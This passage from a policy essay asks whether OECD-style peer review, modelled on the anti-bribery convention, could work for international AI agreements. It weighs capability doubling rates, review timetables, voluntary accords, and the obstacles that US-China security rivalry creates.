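METR, an American research organisation, measures progress in AI by the length of task that a system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute required an 80 per cent success rate and put the doubling time for task length at about four months. Anthropic gave a similar figure in *When AI builds itself* (2026).

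Two years contain six periods of four months, so the tasks would become 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 times longer. If the examiners' report concerned systems that could do one working day's task, the follow-up would concern systems that could do a task of 64 working days, or about three months. The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Growth in task length | One working day becomes |
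|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | About 290 times | More than a working year |
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times | About three months |
| 7 months | 3.4 | About 11 times | About two weeks |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 times | Four days |

The first and third rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about seven months from 2019 to 2025. The last row is a hypothetical slowdown. Nobody knows which row will be closest. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and the best systems had reached that level by the spring of 2026. Progress could slow if developers run short of chips or money, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. A system that can do tasks 64 times as long is not necessarily 64 times as dangerous.

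The evidence would also become outdated during the review. The standard timetable leaves 25 weeks between a country's answers and the debate on its report. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow by a factor of about 2.7 in that period.

This is a serious problem for recommendations about particular tests, but less so for those about institutions. Examiners may learn little about agents from a test designed for chatbots, and the OECD had to revise the Hiroshima questionnaire after less than sixteen months, partly to cover agents. A law that requires developers to report serious incidents, or gives a regulator access to their records, should remain useful for longer.

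The Working Group can also demand a report at every plenary, roughly every three months. Task length would grow by a factor of only about 1.7 in that time. An AI review could make this the normal interval and add an immediate review after any serious incident. The obstacle would be money and staff. The bribery group is already short of money, which is why Bonucci and Daniel chose low-cost changes over new permanent structures. AI companies and governments spend enough on the technology that they could pay for better reviews if they were willing to.

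### The case for a soft start

The 1994 Recommendation was vague, but its built-in review helped turn it into a treaty. Advocates of voluntary AI schemes could reasonably hope for something similar. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's signatories as acknowledging that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". However, they set no date for deciding. A firm date would require almost nothing of the signatories now and would make it harder to drop the subject later.

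The Hiroshima framework could also be made stricter in small steps. The OECD can already ask organisations for unpublished evidence, so the G7 could instruct it to check, say, five randomly chosen reports a year. Every organisation would then have some reason to report accurately, because any report might be checked. Later, the OECD could publish its findings whether or not the organisation agreed, and extend the checks to governments once enough of them had laws to examine.

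Technical work can also begin before there is much trust. The bribery group's early work on definitions later let it draft the treaty quickly. If American and Chinese experts compared testing methods now, their governments might not have to start with definitions if a serious accident later made them want an agreement. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thought the September summit's limited results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, but that talks could help both sides understand the risks and build some confidence.

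Companies may also help. Honest exporters wanted their rivals to face the same rules on bribery, and the developers who backed Amodei's call for a slowdown have a similar interest, since no company wants to pause while its competitors continue.

This argument depends on having enough time and political support. The Convention took effect almost five years after the 1994 Recommendation, even though the United States was pressing other countries to accept stricter rules. In 2026 the United States leads in AI and opposes global rules on it, so the pressure would have to come from elsewhere.

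### When governments see a security race

Peer review was least effective when a government believed something more important was at stake, as Britain did in the BAE case and the United States did in 2025. *Peer review and compliance with international anticorruption norms*, Jongen's study of the delegates, also found that political will was crucial.

Security would be an issue for an AI agreement from the start. The American and Chinese governments both see AI as a strategic advantage, and a rule that slowed one country could look to its generals like help for the other. A government that dropped a bribery case on security grounds had to explain an unusual exception, but it could cite security for almost any advanced AI system, since a model that writes software well may also help to attack computers.

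Finding suitable examiners for an AI agreement would be difficult. French officials could examine Britain over an arms deal in which France was a competitor, because they mainly needed documents about how Britain had reached its decision. American officials would be very unlikely to let Chinese experts question OpenAI's engineers about an unreleased model, and China would be just as reluctant to admit Americans. Examiners from smaller countries would be more acceptable, but they might lack the expertise or be afraid to offend a government whose chips or trade their countries depend on.

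Peer review looks much more promising for improving how countries supervise AI developers than for restraining the race between countries. Governments could examine whether each country requires incident reports, whether its regulator has enough experts, and whether anyone investigates a developer that breaks its promises. They could do most of this without access to secret models. But a country could do well in such a review while running a reckless military programme, so its competitors would be unwise to treat a good report as evidence of restraint. They would need other checks, such as data centre inspections, which also depend on the country's consent.

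An agreement that does cover sensitive systems should establish beforehand how national security claims will be judged. The Convention's negotiators left this out, so the examiners in the BAE case had to devise a test after the investigation was over. The states in an AI agreement could name a few evaluators in advance, with security clearance from the country concerned. These evaluators would see the evidence and publish only whether it supported the claim. A government could still refuse to admit them, but the other states would know about the refusal within weeks.
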